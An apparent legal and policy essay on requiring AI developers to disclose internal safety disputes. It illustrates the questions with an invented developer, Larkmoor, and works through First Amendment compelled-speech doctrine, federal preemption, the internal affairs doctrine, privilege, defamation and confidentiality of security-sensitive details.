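If every objection led to a report, about 4% of the reports would concern a dangerous model. That is four times the rate among all releases, so an objection is some evidence of danger, but a reader who took each one as proof would nearly always be wrong. Limiting reports to resignations would raise the share to about 17%, but the public would then hear nothing about eight of the ten dangerous models.

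If AI developers disclosed disputes regularly, readers might learn to keep them in proportion. The Fed has long published dissenting votes, and a single dissent does not normally cause alarm. Giving the majority's reasons alongside the objector's can also help. But investors do not always take dissent calmly. Chinese companies' share prices fell after directors' objections became public.

Confidential filing suits this problem best. A regulator could see the test results and compare disputes across developers, which a newspaper reader cannot do. However, the public could not check whether the regulator was too lenient. Publishing yearly totals would help a little, but readers could not tell from a total which model had worried people. Delaying publication would let the company include the results of further tests, but customers might already be using the model by the time the public read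 about the dispute.

### Reports that nobody reads

Even accurate reports are useless if nobody reads them. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider) reviews disclosure rules for consumers, borrowers, medical patients and others, and argues that such rules fail to inform people or improve their decisions, largely because people cannot use what they receive. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) compares the resulting disclosures to fine print and to online terms that everybody clicks past, and concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

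One scholar replied in The Regulatory Review that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overlook many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. A second reply in the same publication questioned whether documented failures justify dismissing disclosure altogether.

Reports of safety disputes would need only a few expert readers, such as a regulator, a journalist or a large customer's lawyers, who could alert everyone else. A borrower, by contrast, must understand the fine print of a long contract alone, usually once and in a hurry. There would also be few reports to read. If each developer reported three departures a year, as in the earlier estimate, ten developers would produce about 30 reports a year.

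Repetition is a greater danger than volume. In most of those 30 reports, companies would probably state that nothing was wrong, and they would soon settle on standard wording, as companies in India have. A reader who had seen 25 nearly identical reports might skim the one that mattered. Even a frank account can go almost unnoticed, as Mielle's letter did.

A narrower trigger would help here, and so would stating in the first line of every report whether there was a safety dispute. Widening the duty to every written concern, to prevent evasion like Larkmoor's, would produce more reports, but the public might learn less from them. Confidential filing would send the reports to a regulator, which might have too few staff to read them, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had. Delaying disclosure would not reduce the number of reports, and a journalist is less likely to read one about a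 model that the developer has already replaced.

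## Constitutional and other legal limits on forced disclosure

If a law required Larkmoor, an invented AI developer, to publish the reasons for its safety chair's resignation, Larkmoor could ask a court to block the law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people from being forced to speak. Courts have held that this protection covers accurate facts as well as opinions, so a duty to describe a boardroom dispute is compelled speech.

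Compelled speech is often lawful. Governments require companies to disclose ingredients and quarterly profits, for example. Whether a court upholds a particular disclosure requirement depends largely on which legal test it applies.

### How courts test forced disclosure

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests, including strict scrutiny and the intermediate *Central Hudson* test. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts often apply the *Central Hudson* test, under which the government needs only a substantial interest, but the law must directly advance that interest and demand no more than necessary.

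The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe other costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this test.

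In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court limited which disclosure laws qualify for the more lenient review under *Zauderer*. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about services the state offered, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not describe the centres' own services and because abortion was a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to include a 29-word statement in their advertising, in as many as 13 languages, and the Court found this unduly burdensome.

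Companies now argue that a required fact is controversial whenever people disagree about it. This argument has had mixed results in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2019, the court upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones, but courts in the circuit later blocked cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. A disagreement among directors about whether a model is dangerous is much like the disagreement among those scientists.

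### Conflict minerals, share buybacks and hate speech

The SEC lost the best-known case of this kind. Congress had told it to require companies to investigate whether minerals in their products financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies then had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down that statement by two votes to one. The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also called the phrase "conflict free" a metaphor that made a company "confess blood on its hands", even if the company disagreed that it was to blame. The SEC could not show that the statement would reduce violence in the Congo, and Congress had held no hearings on the provision's likely effects. The rest of the report survived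 because the manufacturers had objected only to the statement.

A second SEC rule, which required companies that bought back their own shares to explain why, survived a First Amendment challenge. Business groups argued that a motive is a matter of opinion, but the Fifth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023) held that a company's reasons for its actions are purely factual. The court also found the burden light because each company could write its own explanation and had to include it only in SEC filings. It still ruled against the SEC because the agency had ignored suggestions for measuring the rule's costs and benefits. The court's First Amendment reasoning is now a weaker precedent because it relied on an earlier decision about social media that the Supreme Court set aside in 2024 on other grounds.

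In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's requirement that large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and several other kinds of content. The court found that these reports were probably not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and told the lower court to block the requirement. It did not decide whether California could make the companies report their existing terms of service without reference to those categories. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, the law professor Goldman (2024) thought that even the duty to post the terms had serious constitutional defects.

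### The challenge to California's training-data law

The same court is now considering California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and destroys trade secrets.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied the intermediate test instead of *Zauderer* and, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

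xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A broad win for xAI could endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer he expected the courts to lean towards the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. Even a narrow ruling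 would give developers a better basis for challenging each new disclosure law if judges settled on the intermediate test.

xAI has also sued Colorado over a law on AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and housing. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that this suit, too, alleges compelled speech on contentious public issues.

### Reporting a departure, a disagreement or its substance

The least a law could require is a sentence such as "Ines Calder stopped chairing the safety committee on 16 April." Nobody could dispute it, and it would take almost no effort to write, so it would very likely pass *Zauderer*. It would probably pass the intermediate test too, because the government could hardly require less. A court might still decide that the sentence is not commercial speech because it is not meant to sell anything, and then apply strict scrutiny. But that reasoning would also threaten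 many routine business filings, which gives judges a reason to avoid it.

Requiring Larkmoor to say whether there was a disagreement is riskier, and how much riskier depends largely on what it is asked. The question "Was there a safety dispute?" makes the company apply the government's category to its own conduct, as the "conflict free" label did. Answering "no" might not avoid this problem, because the Ninth Circuit objected to California's categories even for companies that had chosen not to define them.

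Asking "Did Calder vote against a release, or object to one in writing, in the past 12 months?" is safer than asking about a "safety dispute" because the answer can be checked against the minutes. The public notice required by the constructed duty should therefore cover recorded objections instead. The duty's list of subjects should also omit the phrase "given the harm it might do", since a company could argue that answering would concede the harm.

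The description of the dispute is the disclosure most vulnerable to legal challenge. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning supports requiring it, because Roe's reason for rejecting the committee's advice is a fact about Roe, whether or not the reason was good. But Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement to report on children's online safety because it required businesses "to opine on" the risks. Larkmoor's lawyers would argue that explaining a dispute over biological risk requires the same kind of opinion. A rule limited to who proposed what, how people voted and what reasons they gave would be easier to defend than one requiring the company to say whether the model was safe.

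The response letter raises a different problem because Larkmoor could object to publishing Calder's criticism. The Supreme Court upheld a similar objection in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), when it stopped California from making a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. The simplest answer is for Calder to send her letter to the regulator, which would publish it. Nobody would force her to speak, and Larkmoor would not have to distribute her views.

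Reporting only the departure is safest, but readers would learn little from it. A better compromise would have the company publish the departure and any recorded objection, and give the regulator a fuller description in confidence. In the minerals case, the D.C. Circuit pointed to a similar alternative in which companies would submit information and the government would publish its own list. The same court had also rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting confidentially to the SEC in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), partly because the agency was the only audience. Confidentiality is important because the reports in *X Corp.* went to California's attorney general for publication.

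Under this compromise, the public might not hear the company's side. But once Calder's letter was online, Larkmoor would have a strong reason to volunteer its side.

Lawmakers would also have to choose the law's stated purpose carefully. If the purpose were to prevent disasters, a court applying intermediate scrutiny might ask for evidence, and no study shows that reporting boardroom disputes makes AI models safer. A narrower purpose would be to inform customers and investors about the oversight of a product they are paying for. The disclosure would achieve much of that purpose by itself, and lawmakers could more easily argue that the report is commercial speech.

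### Why securities disclosure has mostly been treated differently

Since 2004, Item 5.02(a) has required companies to describe directors' disagreements, and no court appears to have held that this violates the First Amendment. Hewlett-Packard settled, so its case did not test the question. Judge Srinivasan, who dissented in the minerals case, wrote that nobody thinks "garden-variety" disclosures to investors raise a significant First Amendment problem.

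This makes sense because securities disclosure protects investors who know less than the seller, much as the correction in *Zauderer* protected clients from an incomplete offer. Companies also choose to raise money from the public, and most benefit when investors trust other companies' filings.

The D.C. Circuit's majority would not extend this relaxed review to every disclosure requirement Congress put in a securities law. For example, it said a duty to disclose board members' political ideologies should not get such review "just because Congress used the 'securities' label". The SEC itself had acknowledged that the minerals rule served a humanitarian purpose and differed from its usual investor-protection rules.

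A duty to report safety disputes for the public's benefit could run into the same difficulty if Congress added it to Form 8-K. Extending Item 5.02 to Anthropic's trustees would be easier to defend, because the trustees elect most of the board and investors have an obvious interest in knowing why one quits. That argument doesn't apply to a private developer with no public investors, so a law covering OpenAI today would have to rely on its customers' interests or on public safety.

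A company can generally challenge an SEC rule in the appeals court for its home region or in Washington, D.C. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, could therefore avoid the Fifth Circuit, whose buyback ruling is the most helpful to the SEC. LawAI points out that if xAI wins its appeal on broad grounds, the ruling might also affect ordinary financial disclosure.

### Federal preemption of state duties

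Congress can preempt, or override, state law. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state transparency rules, probably including any duty to report safety disputes. If the bill passed in that form, a state could not avoid preemption by renaming the duty. For the duty to survive, Congress would have to include it in the federal law or expressly let states keep their own.

As introduced, the bill also does not say what happens to preemption if a court strikes down the federal disclosure duties. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* warns that a win for xAI would expose federal transparency rules to the same challenge as state ones. In the worst case, preemption could still block state rules after a court strikes down the federal ones, leaving developers subject to neither. A sentence ending preemption if the federal duties are struck down would solve this.

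States have more freedom to require disclosure until Congress acts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Since 1996, however, federal law has barred states from imposing conditions on the documents that nationally listed companies file with the SEC. California therefore could not dictate the contents of Anthropic's Form 8-K, though it could probably require a separate safety report.

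### State power over a company's internal affairs

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. Without this rule, a company operating in 50 states might face 50 sets of rules for electing its board. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so California generally cannot decide who may remove their directors or what duties those directors owe shareholders.

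A state can regulate a company's dealings with the outside world, and a duty to report a dispute does not change anyone's vote. In *Friese v. Superior Court* (2005), a California appeals court applied the state's insider-trading law to a Delaware corporation's officers because the law protected the public as well as the company. California could make a similar argument for requiring a safety report.

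The constructed duty goes further in one respect, by requiring a developer to give 21 days' notice before cutting a safety body's powers. This would delay a decision that Delaware law lets the board make at once. If California imposed that delay, a developer could plausibly object. California could instead require notice within a few days after the change. Delaware or Congress could require the advance notice, since the internal affairs doctrine only settles which state's law applies.

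### Legal advice

Boards often discuss risky decisions with a lawyer present. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but it does not protect the underlying facts. Privilege would let Larkmoor withhold a lawyer's memo on whether releasing Heron would break the law, but not the fact that Roe had rejected the committee's advice.

The privilege belongs to the company, so Calder could not waive it in her response. Larkmoor also could not safely show the memo to a regulator, because most federal appeals courts hold that a company that gives privileged material to the government loses the privilege against everyone else, including investors who sue. Congress has let banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing protection from other parties. It could do the same for AI developers, but a state could not guarantee that protection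 in federal court.

A company that sends all its safety discussions through its lawyers can claim that they are privileged, and no remedy fully solves this problem. A judge can inspect disputed documents privately and reject false claims of privilege, but the regulator must first know that the documents exist. Requiring the company to list the documents it has withheld, with their dates and authors, would help.

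### Defamation

A truthful report is not defamatory, but people can still sue over one. Roe might sue Calder for implying that he was reckless, and Calder might sue Larkmoor for implying that she was difficult.

Brokerage firms already face defamation claims over disclosures they are required to make. When a broker leaves, the firm must file Form U5, and if it dismissed the broker, it must explain why. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court gave firms absolute protection from defamation claims over what they write on the form, because regulators need candid reports. Other states give less protection, typically shielding only statements made in good faith.

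A safety-reporting law could give companies absolute protection for the facts it requires them to disclose, such as votes and dates, but not for insults they add. Departing directors could have the qualified privilege that Eckstein and Granov recommend. A wealthy company could still file a weak case to frighten a director, but the law could reduce that threat by letting a judge dismiss the suit early and making the company pay the director's legal costs.

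### Details that could help an attacker

Confidential reports to a regulator are useful only if they stay confidential, so a new federal reporting law should explicitly exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. Existing federal law exempts classified material and many trade secrets, but relying on those exemptions would leave officials to argue over each request. A state reporting law would also need its own exemption. An explicit exemption would weaken a claim like xAI's that disclosure destroys the value of trade secrets, although someone could still hack the regulator.

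Sometimes even a short public notice would reveal too much. Suppose a director resigned because Larkmoor had left a flaw in the system protecting its model weights. Announcing a dispute over security would tell hackers where to look. The regulator could let Larkmoor delay that part of the notice until it had fixed the flaw, but set a deadline and require a written reason for any extension.

Delaying disclosure does not help if the danger is permanent. If volunteers had found a new way to make a pathogen more lethal, the method would never be safe to publish. The company could still say that a director had opposed the release, but not what the volunteers had found. A full public account would also be impossible if the evidence were classified, because only officials with security clearance could see it, and Calder could face prosecution for describing it in her own response.
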